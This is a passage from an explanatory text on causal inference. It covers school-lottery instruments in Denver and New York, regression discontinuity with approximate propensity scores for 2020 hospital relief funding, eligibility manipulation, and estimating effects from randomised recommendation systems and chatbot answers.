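| Ready for college, percentage points | 7.0 | 5.1 (1.3) |

Most of the apparent SAT advantage was thus selection bias, while the effects on graduation and college preparation largely remained after accounting for it. The two college measures partly reflect whether students took advanced courses, which Grade A schools are more likely to offer.

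The bias was worst for screened schools, which looked far more effective than they were because they selected students by test scores. Their estimated effect on mathematics scores was 17.0 points a year with plain regression, but 2.1 with the instrument. For Grade A lottery schools, the two estimates were close, at 2.0 and 1.8 points respectively.

The published study concludes that screened and lottery schools have similar effects, but this is less certain. *Impact Evaluation in Matching Markets with General Tie-Breaking* (2017), an earlier working paper by the same four economists, reported gains at lottery schools but no measurable effect at screened ones. The mathematics estimate for screened schools rose from 0.6 points in the 2021 draft to 2.1 a year later. Both estimates have standard errors above 1, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a gain of about 4 points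 a year.

### The school a student would otherwise attend

The estimated effect of a charter school depends on where its students would otherwise have gone. In Denver, among students who enrolled in a charter school only because they received an offer, about 41% would otherwise have gone to a traditional public school. Another 41% would have gone to an "innovation school", a district school with exemptions from some union rules, and 16% to a magnet school, which serves students with particular styles of learning. The 0.42 is the gain over this mix of schools. The same charter schools could have a different measured effect in a city with better alternatives.

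The alternatives to an offer from a single school can include places the student likes more. In the example with a common lottery number, a student who ranks B first and A second gets A with probability 1/6. If the student doesn't get an offer from A, they have a place at B with probability 2/5 and at neither school with probability 3/5.

Differences among schools can also violate the exclusion restriction. The Denver analysis records only whether a student attended some charter school. Suppose the 31% who would attend one even without an offer get into a better charter school when they receive an offer, and this raises their scores by 0.1 standard deviations. The average score of students with offers then rises by 0.03, although the recorded charter attendance of the 31% doesn't change. Dividing by the 0.44 change in enrolment gives an error of 0.07 standard deviations in the estimated effect.

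Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues responded by estimating separate effects for network charters, other charters and innovation schools, with a separate offer as the instrument for each. Compared with the remaining schools, which were mostly traditional ones, network charters raised mathematics scores by 0.47 and reading scores by 0.15, so the conclusion about mathematics still holds. However, this calculation assumes that each type of school has the same effect on every student, which is the older assumption that monotonicity was meant to replace. They also found that charter schools raised mathematics scores by 0.40 when students had ranked them first and by 0.24 when students had ranked them lower, which casts some doubt on this assumption. Families may be choosing schools that suit their children, or the schools they rank first may be better.

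In New York, an offer could similarly move a student from one Grade A school to another. The researchers conclude that this does little harm because they found screened and lottery schools to be similar, so the conclusion is only as strong as that finding.

### Families who leave

Some families who lose a lottery may move away or choose a private school, and the district then has no test scores for their children. This is a mild form of the selective labels problem. If the families who leave are unusually ambitious, the remaining students without an offer will look weaker than the full group of students who lost the lottery, and the school's effect will look too large.

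Denver students with a charter offer were 3 to 4 percent more likely to have later test scores on record. Even if the additional students differed from the rest by one standard deviation, the estimated effect would change by only about 0.1. That is too small to explain the gain of 0.42 in mathematics, but it could explain more than half of the 0.17 gain in reading. When Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues dropped the 5 percent of applicants for whom the imbalance was greatest, the results hardly changed. In New York, students with and without Grade A offers were about equally likely to have recorded outcomes.

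### Students whose offers were never in doubt

Both studies exclude students who were certain to get an offer or had no chance of one. In New York, this removes three quarters of the applicants who listed a Grade A school. Those who remained had somewhat higher earlier test scores than applicants in general. Among them, two-stage least squares gives the most weight to groups in which the chance of an offer is near 1/2, since these have many students both with and without offers. Jiafeng Chen (2021) derives the average that this approach implicitly estimates when effects differ freely between students. He also sets out which effects the data can identify in a range of assignment systems, including those that combine lotteries with test scores.

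The exclusion matters most when a district plans a large change. A lottery comparison holds the cut-offs fixed. If the district opens many more charter places, cut-offs become more lenient at charter schools and often at the schools the new charter students would otherwise have attended. Students who never applied to a charter school may then get one of the places those students leave free. *Roy Models in Centralized Assignment Mechanisms* (2026) argues that effects at admission cut-offs generally do not determine the effects of such changes. It proposes combining the cut-off effects with the choices of students far from any cut-off and with assumptions about how students select programmes, which gives a range of possible effects instead of one number.

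*Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (2025) shows how to combine the lottery method with an analysis of the whole market when an intervention changes the match for everyone. This requires more assumptions. The intervention must affect outcomes only through the school each student gets. A student's chance of getting a school must also be uncorrelated with how well that student would do there, both when the intervention applies to everyone and when it applies to no one. This second condition would fail if families rank schools highly because those schools suit their children, which is one explanation for Denver's larger effects at first-choice schools.

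Boston provides some direct evidence that lottery results can carry over to an expansion. The city opened more charter schools after a change in the law, and Cohodes, Setren and Walters found that the new schools raised achievement by about as much as earlier lottery studies had suggested.

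## Hospital relief money granted by a fixed eligibility formula

As in New York's screened schools, a cut-off on a single scale, such as a test score, can take the place of a lottery. Many public programmes use several cut-offs at once and no lottery. In June 2020 the US government paid $10 billion to hospitals under such a rule, and Narita and Yata used the rule to estimate the money's effects. Their method also applies to any other selection rule that an analyst can run on a computer.

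### The rule

Congress had set aside $175 billion for hospitals and other healthcare providers during the COVID-19 pandemic, mostly through the CARES Act of March 2020. On 9 June the US Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS (2020), announced that $10 billion of this would go to "safety net" hospitals, which treat many poor patients and make little profit. A hospital had to meet three conditions:

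- Its disproportionate patient percentage was at least 20.2%. This figure is the sum of two shares. One is the share of Medicare patients' hospital days that belong to people on a federal benefit for the poor (Medicare is public insurance, mainly for the elderly). The other is the share of all hospital days that belong to people on Medicaid, the public insurance for low earners, who lack Medicare hospital cover.
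- It provided at least $25,000 of uncompensated care per bed in a year, meaning care that nobody paid for.
- Its profit margin was 3% or less.

A formula also set the size of each payment. HHS multiplied each eligible hospital's patient percentage by its number of beds to get a score, then divided the $10 billion in proportion to the scores, with a minimum of $5 million and a maximum of $50 million. For example, a hospital with 200 beds and a percentage of 36% has a score of 72. If the scores of all eligible hospitals add up to 56,000, it receives about $12.9 million. More than half of the eligible hospitals received the minimum.

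Narita and Yata applied the rule to hospital accounts for 2018 and found 781 eligible hospitals and 3,852 ineligible ones. Their main outcome is the number of patient-days for adult inpatients with confirmed or suspected COVID-19 from 31 July to 6 August 2020, so a patient who stayed all seven days counts seven times. Eligible hospitals averaged 137 patient-days and ineligible ones 98. But the eligible hospitals also had more beds (188 against 135), lower profit margins (−7% against 4%) and poorer patients, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

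### Why hospitals near a cut-off are comparable

The rule is deterministic, so two hospitals with the same three figures always get the same result. If profit margin were the only criterion, a hospital with a margin of 2.9% would qualify and one with 3.1% would not. But margins depend on many small things, such as whether an insurer settles a large bill in December or January, and a difference of 0.2 points does little to predict how many COVID-19 patients a hospital will have.

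The formal assumption is continuity. Average patient numbers would change only gradually as the margin rose from 2% to 4% if no hospital received money, or if every hospital did. Funding falls suddenly at 3%, so a sudden change in patient numbers there must be an effect of the funding. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. If hospitals just below the cut-off had 128 patient-days, hospitals just above it had 121, and the difference in funding were $14 million, the effect would be 7/14 = 0.5 patient-days per $1 million. This is the ratio estimator again, with eligibility as the instrument and funding as the treatment.

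With three criteria, the boundary between eligible and ineligible hospitals is a surface instead of a single cut-off. If each hospital is plotted as a point in three dimensions, one for each criterion, the eligible hospitals fill a block in one corner, separated from the rest by three flat faces. An analyst could study one face at a time, for example by looking at hospitals near the 3% margin that clearly meet the other two conditions. But this would divide the already small group of hospitals near the boundary into three.

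Some algorithms compute a single risk score and select everyone above a cut-off, so an analyst could treat that score as the only input. This fails if the score takes only a few values. Narita and Yata give the example of a decision tree that selects people only if two inputs are both positive. The tree produces just three scores, two below the cut-off and one above. Nobody's score is near the cut-off, although many people have inputs close to zero.

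### The approximate propensity score

Their solution is to ask what the rule would do to a hospital's close neighbours, including imaginary ones. Let A(x) be the probability that the rule selects a unit with inputs x, which is always 0 or 1 for the hospital rule. Let B(x, δ) be the ball of radius δ around x, and V(δ) its volume. The approximate propensity score is the average of A over this ball as the ball shrinks:

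$$p^A(x)=\lim_{\delta\to 0}\frac{1}{V(\delta)}\int_{B(x,\delta)}A(u)\,du$$

Narita and Yata prove that, given continuity, the data identify the effect of being selected by the rule at a point x if this score is strictly between 0 and 1 there. If the score is 1, almost all of the unit's nearest neighbours are selected, and if it is 0, almost none are, so in either case there is no comparison group. The data can identify the average effect over a region only if the score is strictly between 0 and 1 almost everywhere in that region. Identifying the local average treatment effect, rather than the effect of selection, also requires monotonicity, and the rule must change the treatment of at least some units.

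When an algorithm randomises, the score is usually the selection probability, as in a lottery. The hospital rule never randomises, so the score is strictly between 0 and 1 only on the boundary. The data therefore cannot identify the average effect for any group of hospitals away from the boundary.

A simpler rule with two cut-offs would select a hospital if both of its inputs were above zero. The boundary of the eligible region would then be two straight edges that meet at a right angle. A small circle centred on an edge has half its area in the eligible region, so the score there is 1/2. A circle centred on the corner has only a quarter of its area in the region, so the score is 1/4. The real rule has three cut-offs, so its boundary has three flat faces. The score is 1/2 on a face, 1/4 where two faces meet and 1/8 where all three meet.

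No hospital in a real dataset lies exactly on the boundary, so in practice the analyst fixes a small radius. Hospitals near the boundary then also get scores between 0 and 1. For a hospital outside a straight edge, at a distance of half the radius, the eligible share of the circle is

$$\frac{\arccos(0.5)-0.5\sqrt{1-0.5^2}}{\pi}\approx 0.20$$

The table gives the scores for the rule with two cut-offs. The rows about an edge apply when the corner is more than one radius away.

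| Position of the hospital | Score as the radius shrinks to zero | Score with a fixed radius |
|---|---|---|
| More than one radius inside the boundary | 1 | 1 |
| Half a radius inside an edge | 1 | 0.80 |
| On an edge | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At the corner | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Half a radius outside an edge | 0 | 0.20 |
| More than one radius outside the boundary | 0 | 0 |

With three inputs the circle becomes a sphere, and the scores half a radius from a wall are 0.84 and 0.16.

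### From scores to an estimate

For a complicated algorithm, nobody can calculate these areas by hand. Narita and Yata approximate them by simulation:

1. Standardise each input to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that one radius makes sense for percentages and dollars alike.
2. Draw many random points from the ball around each hospital. The CARES Act study draws 10,000.
3. Run the eligibility rule on every point.
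4. Average the answers. If 8,000 of the 10,000 points are eligible, the hospital's score is 0.80.
5. Keep only the hospitals with a score strictly between 0 and 1.
6. Run two-stage least squares on these hospitals, with eligibility as the instrument and the score as a control.

The last step consists of two regressions:

$$D_i=\gamma_0+\gamma_1Z_i+\gamma_2\,p^s(X_i;\delta)+\nu_i$$

$$Y_i=\beta_0+\beta_1D_i+\beta_2\,p^s(X_i;\delta)+\varepsilon_i$$

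Here Z is eligibility, D is funding in millions of dollars, Y is the number of patient-days and p^s is the simulated score. β₁ is the effect of $1 million in funding on the number of patient-days.

In Denver, some students with the same score had offers and others did not, so researchers could compare them directly. Here, near a flat stretch of the eligibility boundary, every hospital with a score of 0.80 is eligible and every hospital with a score of 0.20 is not. The score instead measures how far inside or outside the boundary a hospital lies. The regression fits a straight line to this distance and attributes any remaining jump between eligible and ineligible hospitals to eligibility. With one input and a cut-off at c, the score within the window is (x − c)/2δ + 1/2, and Narita and Yata show that the estimate is identical to a standard regression discontinuity estimate that uses the same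 slope on both sides.

As the radius shrinks and the sample grows, the estimate approaches a weighted average of the effects along the whole boundary. Parts of the boundary get more weight if many units lie near them, or if eligibility changes the treatment more there. The analyst does not need to locate the boundary. Adding inputs to the rule is also less of a problem than in most methods that rely on close neighbours, because units only have to be near some part of the boundary, not near one another. For a small radius, the number of units near the boundary grows in proportion to the radius, however many inputs the rule has.

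### Estimates for COVID-19 patients

In the December 2021 draft of the study, eligibility added about $14 million to a hospital's funding. The estimated effect of each $1 million depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Hospitals | Extra patient-days per $1 million (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 3,532 | 5.58 (0.68) |
| Plain regression, controlling for the three inputs | 3,532 | 3.25 (0.89) |
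| Two-stage least squares without the score | 3,532 | 2.77 (0.58) |
| With the score, radius 0.01 | 73 | −1.03 (5.64) |
| With the score, radius 0.05 | 392 | −3.10 (4.99) |
| With the score, radius 0.075 | 547 | −4.08 (4.57) |
| With the score, radius 0.1 | 719 | −2.91 (3.58) |
| With the score, radius 0.25 | 1,389 | 0.15 (1.59) |
| With the score, radius 0.5 | 1,947 | −0.31 (1.21) |

(The draft's introduction gives 3.25 as the result of two-stage least squares without controls, but its table of results gives 2.77 for that method.)

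Using eligibility as an instrument without controlling for the score leaves the estimate biased, because eligible hospitals across the country differ from ineligible ones in size and in the patients they serve. Controlling for the score makes the positive effect disappear. Narita and Yata conclude that the money had little or no effect and mostly went to hospitals that already had more COVID-19 patients. The weekly estimates stay close to zero until April 2021. They rise in the winter of 2020–21 for the hospitals with the lowest revenue, but no difference between hospital types is statistically significant. Narita and Yata (2024) reach the same overall conclusion in *Algorithm as Experiment*, the latest version of the study.

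Given the standard errors in the 2021 draft, this conclusion should be more cautious. With a radius of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to 7 patient-days per $1 million, which includes the plain regression estimate of 5.58. At the upper end, $14 million would add about 95 patient-days, compared with an average of 125 at hospitals near the boundary. With a radius of 0.1, the interval excludes 5.58 but not 2.77 or 3.25. The estimates for intensive care are more precise. With the same radius, $1 million adds an estimated 0.16 patient-days (standard error 0.60), compared with 1.67 in the plain regression and 0.95 in two-stage least squares without the score. The data therefore show that the plain regression was badly biased, but they don't rule out a modest benefit.

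### Choosing the radius

A larger radius brings in more hospitals and makes the estimate more precise, but the hospitals being compared are less alike. Narita and Yata check this by running the same regression on hospital characteristics from before the pandemic, which the funding cannot have changed. Without controls, eligible hospitals had 54 more beds and 454 more employees than ineligible ones. Controlling for the score with a radius of 0.05 reduces the differences to 3 beds and 38 employees. The estimates with a radius of 0.25 or 0.5 are the most precise of those that use the score, but they are also the least credible, because a joint test of all the characteristics finds clear differences between eligible and ineligible hospitals at those radii.

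Passing the test is weaker evidence when there are few hospitals. With a radius of 0.01, only 89 hospitals remain, and the joint test is not significant even though the eligible hospitals have an estimated 199 more beds.

Narita and Yata also tested the method on simulated data with a known true effect of 0.56. Each sample had 10,000 people with 100 inputs. A coin toss determined the recommendation for 1% of them, and a machine-learning model for the rest. Estimates from the coin-toss group alone had a typical error of 0.40. Adding people near the model's decision boundary, using a radius of 0.1, reduced the error to 0.17, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. With a radius of 1, the error was 0.16, but the intervals contained the true effect only 37% of the time. Too large a radius can therefore produce a precise-looking but misleading estimate. There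 is no automatic way to choose the radius for rules with many inputs, so Narita and Yata recommend trying several and checking whether the results agree.

Even with a good radius, the estimate applies only to hospitals near the boundary. Hospitals within a radius of 0.05 were larger than the average eligible hospital and had an average profit margin of −3%, compared with −7% for all eligible hospitals. The estimate can guide a small change in the cut-offs, but it can't show whether the money kept the most fragile hospitals open.

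### Which hospitals actually received money

The method requires the analyst to run the rule exactly as the government did. Narita and Yata knew the formula, but they reconstructed both eligibility and funding from accounts for 2018, while HHS used each hospital's most recent report as of 27 May 2020. Their reconstruction yields 781 hospitals, close to the 758 that a government official estimated would be paid, according to HFMA's *Bad Debt and Charity Care Reporting*. But the two lists may not contain the same hospitals, and errors are most likely near the eligibility boundary, where a small change in the accounts moves a hospital across it.

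Such errors bias the estimated effect towards zero. Suppose the reconstruction puts 10% of the hospitals near the boundary on the wrong side, in both directions. The true funding gap is then 80% of the apparent one, or about $11 million instead of $14 million. The analyst still divides by $14 million, because the funding figures contain the same mistakes, and so underestimates the effect of each $1 million in funding by a fifth.

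HHS also changed the rule a few weeks after the first payments, extending eligibility to hospitals whose profit margin had averaged less than 3% over at least two consecutive years out of the last five. It expected to pay over $3 billion to 215 hospitals, or about $14 million each. A hospital with a margin of 4% in its latest accounts and 1% the year before had missed the first round but could now qualify. The reconstruction counts this hospital as unfunded because it covers only the first $10 billion. The later payments therefore further reduce the true funding gap at the part of the boundary where the profit margin determines eligibility. Neither problem would reduce a real effect to exactly zero unless the gap disappeared, but both mean that the confidence intervals should be wider.

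*Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients* (Buxbaum, 2025), an independent study, avoids these two problems. It uses HHS's payment records and the extended profit test. It also includes a second stream of relief, for "high-impact" hospitals with many early COVID-19 cases, which had its own cut-offs (for example, at least 161 cases by 10 June 2020). Buxbaum combined the six inputs into one number for each hospital, its distance from qualifying for either stream, and kept the 555 hospitals within half a standard deviation of the threshold. The 311 that qualified received about $100,000 per bed, roughly twice as much as the other 244. Nearly every hospital in the country received some basic relief, so both studies estimate the effect of extra money rather than the effect of receiving any relief.

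Buxbaum found that the extra money improved profit margins and liquidity (the ability to pay short-term debts) but had no detectable effect on spending or on the care of Medicare inpatients. In an interview about the study, Brown University School of Public Health's *COVID-19 relief funding stabilized hospital finances, but didn’t improve patient care* (2025), he says that costs rose by 4.6% at hospitals that barely qualified and by 4.5% at those that barely missed. Operating margins rose by 1.6 percentage points at the hospitals that qualified and stayed about the same at those that missed. He interprets this to mean that hospitals concentrated on staying solvent and borrowed less than they otherwise would have.

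This supports the conclusion that extra money did little for patient care, and suggests where the money went. However, the comparison relies on more than the cut-offs. Even after weighting to make the groups similar, the hospitals with extra funding had averaged 81 COVID-19 admissions by 10 June, against 45 for the others. Buxbaum therefore compares each hospital with its own results in 2018 and 2019. That works if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the extra money, which is harder to believe when one group had a much worse first wave.

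### Other effects of eligibility

The exclusion restriction would fail if, for example, a state government gave every hospital on the federal safety-net list another $3 million of state money. The real gap would then be $17 million, and an analyst who divided by 14 would overstate the effect of $1 million by about a fifth. The high-impact payments are less of a concern for Narita and Yata because those payments depended on COVID-19 cases, and a hospital just inside the safety-net boundary should be no more likely to receive them than one just outside.

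Hospitals also share patients, so one hospital's funding can affect another's outcome. If a funded hospital opens a new ward and takes ten patients from an unfunded neighbour, the comparison shows a difference of 20 patients, although the region treats no more people. Patient numbers also depend mainly on how many people nearby fall ill, so they could have stayed the same even if the money improved treatment or prevented staff shortages. Buxbaum's data on staffing and spending are useful because a hospital can change both without more patients arriving.

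### Hospitals that change their figures to qualify

Regression discontinuity fails if units can adjust their inputs to cross the cut-off. Suppose funding has no effect, and there are 100 hospitals just inside the boundary and 100 just outside. Half of each group are well run and have 140 patient-days each, and the other half have 100, so both groups average 120. Now 25 of the well-run hospitals outside rearrange their accounts and qualify. The eligible group then averages 124 patient-days and the ineligible group about 113, and the difference looks like an effect of the money.

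Manipulation is visible in this example because 125 hospitals are now just inside the boundary and only 75 are just outside. Researchers therefore check whether the number of units changes abruptly at the cut-off, as Buxbaum did for all six of his inputs. This check can miss manipulation if similar numbers of units move in and out.

Hospitals could not rewrite their accounts in response to the safety-net rule, because HHS announced it on 9 June 2020 and applied it to reports that it already had on 27 May. The high-impact payments were more open to manipulation. On 8 June HHS asked hospitals to submit updated counts of their COVID-19 admissions within a week, and said in its news release that the counts would determine a second round of funding. HHS gave no cut-off in the release, which makes precise manipulation difficult, but hospitals still had a reason to count generously.

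When a programme announces its rule in advance and runs for years, applicants have time to respond. Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, models this for a rule that is supposed to select the people who would benefit most. One example is a subsidised programme that helps people build a credit history. An applicant can improve their credit record by becoming an authorised user of someone else's card, which costs time or money but doesn't change how much the programme would help them. (Applicants who make real improvements, such as studying harder, present a different problem.)

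In the model, admission to the programme is worth 1 to every applicant, so applicants alter their records whenever the cheapest way of qualifying costs no more than 1. Bong calls the applicants who qualify only by doing this the manipulation band. Manipulation changes the programme's total benefit by the sum of the treatment effects in this band, so it does harm only if the programme would, on balance, make these applicants worse off.

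Bong derives an exact correction for a simple case in which effects are linear in the inputs and the cost of changing one's record rises with the square of the change. If the announced cut-off on the predicted effect is k, everyone whose original predicted effect is at least k − ρ gets in, where ρ is larger when changing one's record costs less. If ρ is 0.9 for everybody, the institution can set the cut-off at 0.9 and admit exactly the people with an effect of zero or more.

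This no longer works when costs differ between groups. Suppose ρ is 0.9 in one group and 0.35 in another. A common cut-off of 0.9 keeps out everyone who would be harmed, but it also turns away people in the second group who would gain up to 0.55. In a simulation with three groups, a rule that ignored manipulation admitted 87% of applicants and achieved about 55% of the possible benefit. The best common cut-off achieved about 96% of the benefit. Separate cut-offs achieved nearly all of it but may be illegal.

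Bong studies how to choose a good rule and assumes that the institution can estimate treatment effects from other data. In the model, people in the manipulation band do just enough to qualify, so their altered records all lie exactly at k. In a group with a single buffer, this leaves nobody between k − ρ and k. A regression discontinuity on the altered records would therefore compare people at the cut-off with people at least a full buffer below it, who are not at all similar. The original records still contain a usable cut-off at k − ρ. An analyst with records from before the announcement could compare people on either side of that point, separately for each group with the same costs. If people in a group differ in their costs or in how much they want to get in, treatment changes gradually around k − ρ, and the comparison loses the sudden change it depends on.

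## Recommendation systems and chatbots that choose at random

Many online services draw random numbers whenever someone opens a page or asks a question, so two similar people can see different things by chance. A researcher who knows the probabilities can then compare what those people do next. The hospital formula used no random numbers, so only hospitals near a cut-off could be compared.

### Where the randomness comes from

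Some of the randomness in recommendation systems is deliberate. A shop that always displayed the item with the most clicks so far would learn little about its other items. Many services therefore use bandit algorithms, which favour options that have done well but keep trying the rest. An ε-greedy algorithm shows the option that looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all the options. With ten options and ε = 0.1, the favourite gets 91% of the views and each of the others gets 1%. Thompson sampling, which randomises more gradually, keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws one value from each range, and displays the item with the highest draw.

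Companies also test new versions of their software by assigning users at random to the old or the new one (an A/B test). Large technology firms run thousands of these tests a year.

Language models are random for a different reason. A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a friendly answer one time and a plain one the next.

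### An online fashion shop

ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion shop, recorded such random choices for seven days in late November 2019. Narita, Aihara and colleagues (2020) describe the project in *Machine Learning as Natural Experiment* (published in Japanese as *自然実験としてのアルゴリズム*). Three panels on the site each recommended three items at a time. For every view of a panel, the site chose at random between an algorithm that displayed items completely at random and one that used Thompson sampling.

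| Panel | Items | Click rate, random display | Click rate, Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 80 | 0.35% | 0.50% |
| Men's | 34 | 0.51% | 0.67% |
| Women's | 46 | 0.48% | 0.64% |

Thompson sampling raised the click rate by about 40% in the first panel and by closer to a third in the other two, though Narita and colleagues report a rise of about 40%.

The log can also predict how an algorithm would perform that has never run. The standard method is inverse-probability weighting, which multiplies each recorded outcome by the new algorithm's probability of showing that item and divides it by the old one's:

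$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

Here a is the item shown, x is what the algorithm knew about the user, and r is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. If the old algorithm showed a coat with probability 2% and the new one would show it with probability 6%, each click on the coat counts three times.

Because both algorithms had actually been run, the researchers could check such predictions. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, used 300,000 records from Thompson sampling to predict the click rate of the random display in the first panel. The typical error was 0.05 percentage points, which is small compared with the true rate of 0.35% but a third of the difference between the two algorithms' click rates. With 10,000 records, the error was 0.19 points. With 300,000 records, the best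 of the seven methods they tried reduced the error to 0.03 points. That method combines limited weights with a model of who clicks on what.

Narita and colleagues then scored twelve algorithms that the shop had never used. The best one used customers' click histories and had a predicted click rate 57% to 65% above that of Thompson sampling, depending on the panel. The shop was still building it into the site when the study came out, so these gains are predictions. They are probably too high, because the highest of twelve noisy predictions is likely to be high partly by chance. The prediction for the first panel also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 33% to 101%.

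These calculations assume that a click depends on the item and its position but not on the two items beside it. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false. Tastes may also change. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (2026), which reuses the data, finds that the items' relative appeal shifted even within the week, so a prediction based on one week's clicks may be wrong about the next.

### Logging the answer that the user did not see

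The shop had at most 80 items in a panel, and each appeared many times, whereas a chatbot may never give the same answer twice. Suppose a company wants to know whether friendly answers make users more likely to return the next day. Its chatbot adapts to each user and is friendlier to lonely people, who would often return even if its answers were plain. Comparing users who got friendly answers with those who got plain ones would therefore introduce selection bias. The company could adjust for recorded features, but it may have no record of who is lonely.

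Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose also logging, for each interaction, an item that the system could have shown but didn't, and how probable that item was relative to the one shown. They call these records logged counterfactual exposures.

The extra item helps because it reveals which choice the system left to chance. The system may have picked a pair of candidate answers to suit the user's hidden traits. But once it has the pair, a random draw decides which of the two the user sees. Let q be the probability of showing the friendlier answer, and let Y(f) and Y(p) be the user's outcomes after the friendly and the plain answer. If the analyst divides each outcome by the probability of the answer shown, and counts outcomes after plain answers as negative, the user's average contribution over many draws would be

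$$q\cdot\frac{Y(f)}{q}-(1-q)\cdot\frac{Y(p)}{1-q}=Y(f)-Y(p)$$

This difference is the effect on that user. If loneliness raises both outcomes, it cancels in the difference, so the analyst doesn't need to measure it or even know that it matters.

The estimator has five steps:

1. For each interaction, record the outcome, both answers and their relative probability.
2. Rate both answers for friendliness.
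3. Drop the interactions in which the two answers are equally friendly.
4. Weight each remaining outcome by 1/P, where P is the probability of the answer shown, given the pair. If the log holds the ratio of the unshown answer's probability to the shown one's, the weight is simply one plus this ratio.
5. Add up the weighted outcomes of users who saw the friendlier answer, subtract those of users who saw the plainer one, and divide by the total number of users kept.

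If the log has several unshown answers for one user, each of them forms a separate pair with the answer shown.

To simplify the arithmetic, this example assumes that 100 users share each pair, though real pairs are often unique to one user. For the first pair below, the system shows the friendly answer with probability 0.8, so friendly answers get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and plain ones get 1/0.2 = 5. The probabilities are reversed for the second pair.

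| | Saw the friendly answer | Returned | Saw the plain answer | Returned | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, people who chat for company | 80 | 60 | 20 | 12 | 15 points |
| Pair 2, people with homework questions | 20 | 8 | 80 | 24 | 10 points |
| Both, without weights | 100 | 68 | 100 | 36 | 32 points |

The weighted difference is (60 × 1.25 − 12 × 5)/100 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points, for the first pair and (8 × 5 − 24 × 1.25)/100 = 0.10, or 10 points, for the second. The estimate over all 200 users is 12.5 points. The unweighted comparison gives 32 points because most of the friendly answers went to people who were likely to return anyway.

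These weights suit a system that first picks two candidates and then draws between them. They would be wrong for another design that Athey and colleagues suggest, which sends a language model the same prompt twice, shows the user one of the answers, and uses the answers' relative probabilities in the same way. Suppose the model gives a friendly answer with probability 0.8 and a plain one with probability 0.2. The chance that the first answer is friendly and the second plain is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the opposite order is equally likely. So if the user always sees the first answer, half of the users with two different answers see the friendly one, and all of them should get the same weight. This matches the simplest case in the paper, in which each item in the pair has a probability of 1/2. The company therefore doesn't need to log any probabilities, only a second answer from the same model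 with the same settings.

### Friendliness and whatever comes with it

The estimate is the effect of friendlier answers as this system produces them. If its friendly answers are also longer and contain fewer facts, the 12.5 points include the effects of length and missing facts. Athey and colleagues call this quantity a conditional treatment-averaged causal effect, because it averages over pairs of answers as well as over users. A positive value means that always showing the friendlier answer in each pair would raise the outcome on average, but adding a kind sentence to a plain answer might not.

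The combined effect may be the one a company needs if it wants to change how often its system picks friendly answers. It is a weaker guide to rewriting the chatbot's standing instructions to ask for more warmth, because the new instructions could produce a different kind of friendly answer. A psychologist who wants to know how people respond to warmth itself would have to separate its effect from those of the answers' other features. One way is to keep only pairs of answers that differ in friendliness but are equally long and equally factual. This leaves fewer pairs and works only for features that someone has measured.

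Dropping the ties in step 3 matters for a similar reason. A user whose two candidate answers were both friendly had no chance of seeing a plain one. If the analyst keeps such users and compares everyone who saw a friendly answer with everyone who saw a plain one, the selection bias returns, because users for whom the system prepares two friendly answers differ from those for whom it prepares two plain ones. If the analyst keeps them but counts their contribution as zero, the estimate shrinks, by half if half of the pairs are ties.

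Athey and colleagues illustrate the method with a mathematical model rather than real data. In the model, a recommender picks the two pitches for a loan that best match a respondent, who then reads one of them, chosen by coin flip. The outcome is whether the respondent approves the loan, and the feature is how concrete the pitch is. A plain regression of approval on concreteness gives the true effect plus a bias. The bias is how much a taste for concreteness raises approval in general, multiplied by how much more of this taste people have when they see a more concrete pitch. If the true effect is 5 points and these two numbers are 10 points and 0.4, the regression gives 9 points. Controlling for recorded tastes removes this bias, but not the bias from hidden traits that the recommender also responds to. The estimate from pairs has neither bias.

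The model also provides a check for bias in an ordinary regression. A pitch that the respondent never saw cannot affect the decision. If its concreteness still helps to predict approval, the recommender is matching pitches to traits that matter for approval, and the regression is probably biased.

### The version of the algorithm as an instrument

A company with no record of unshown answers may still have its old A/B tests. Athey and colleagues report that Hartford and colleagues (2017) combined several experiments on ranking algorithms to estimate the effect of moving an item between positions on the page. Their instrument was the experiment to which each user was randomly assigned. For the chatbot, the instrument would be the software version, and the treatment would be a friendly answer.

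Suppose version B gives friendly answers 10 percentage points more often than version A, and its users return 2 points more often. The ratio estimator from the first section gives 2/10 = 0.2, so a friendly answer would raise the chance of returning by 20 points. This relies on the exclusion restriction, which here means that the version affects users only through friendliness. That is doubtful, because engineers rarely change one thing at a time. If version B also answers a second faster, and users like speed, part of the estimated effect of friendliness is actually due to speed.

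The pair-based method avoids this problem partly by addressing an easier question. It compares two answers from the same version, and its estimate by definition includes the effect of everything that differs between them. A company deciding only whether to launch version B does not need the exclusion restriction either, because it can decide from the 2-point difference.

### Pooling many tests

More tests can separate the effects if they change friendliness and speed in different proportions. Suppose version C also gives friendly answers 10 points more often than version A, but is three seconds faster, and its users return 4 points more often. Versions B and C differ by two seconds and 2 points, so each second saved adds 1 point. Speed therefore accounts for 1 point of version B's gain and friendliness for the other, which makes the effect of a friendly answer 10 points instead of 20.

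*Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables* (Peysakhovich and Eckles, 2017) generalises this calculation by treating each test group as an instrument and using two-stage least squares to estimate the effects of several measured causes at once. This requires at least as many test groups as causes, and the tests must change the causes independently. For example, if every version that made answers friendlier also made them faster in the same proportion, running more tests would not separate the effect of friendliness from the effect of speed.

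Most tests have tiny effects, so pooling them causes the bias from many weak instruments described in the first section. By chance, one test group may have a few more lonely users, who both get more friendly answers and return more often. If the true effects of the tests vary only as much as these chance differences do, half of the bias of plain regression remains, and adding more tests of the same size does not reduce it.

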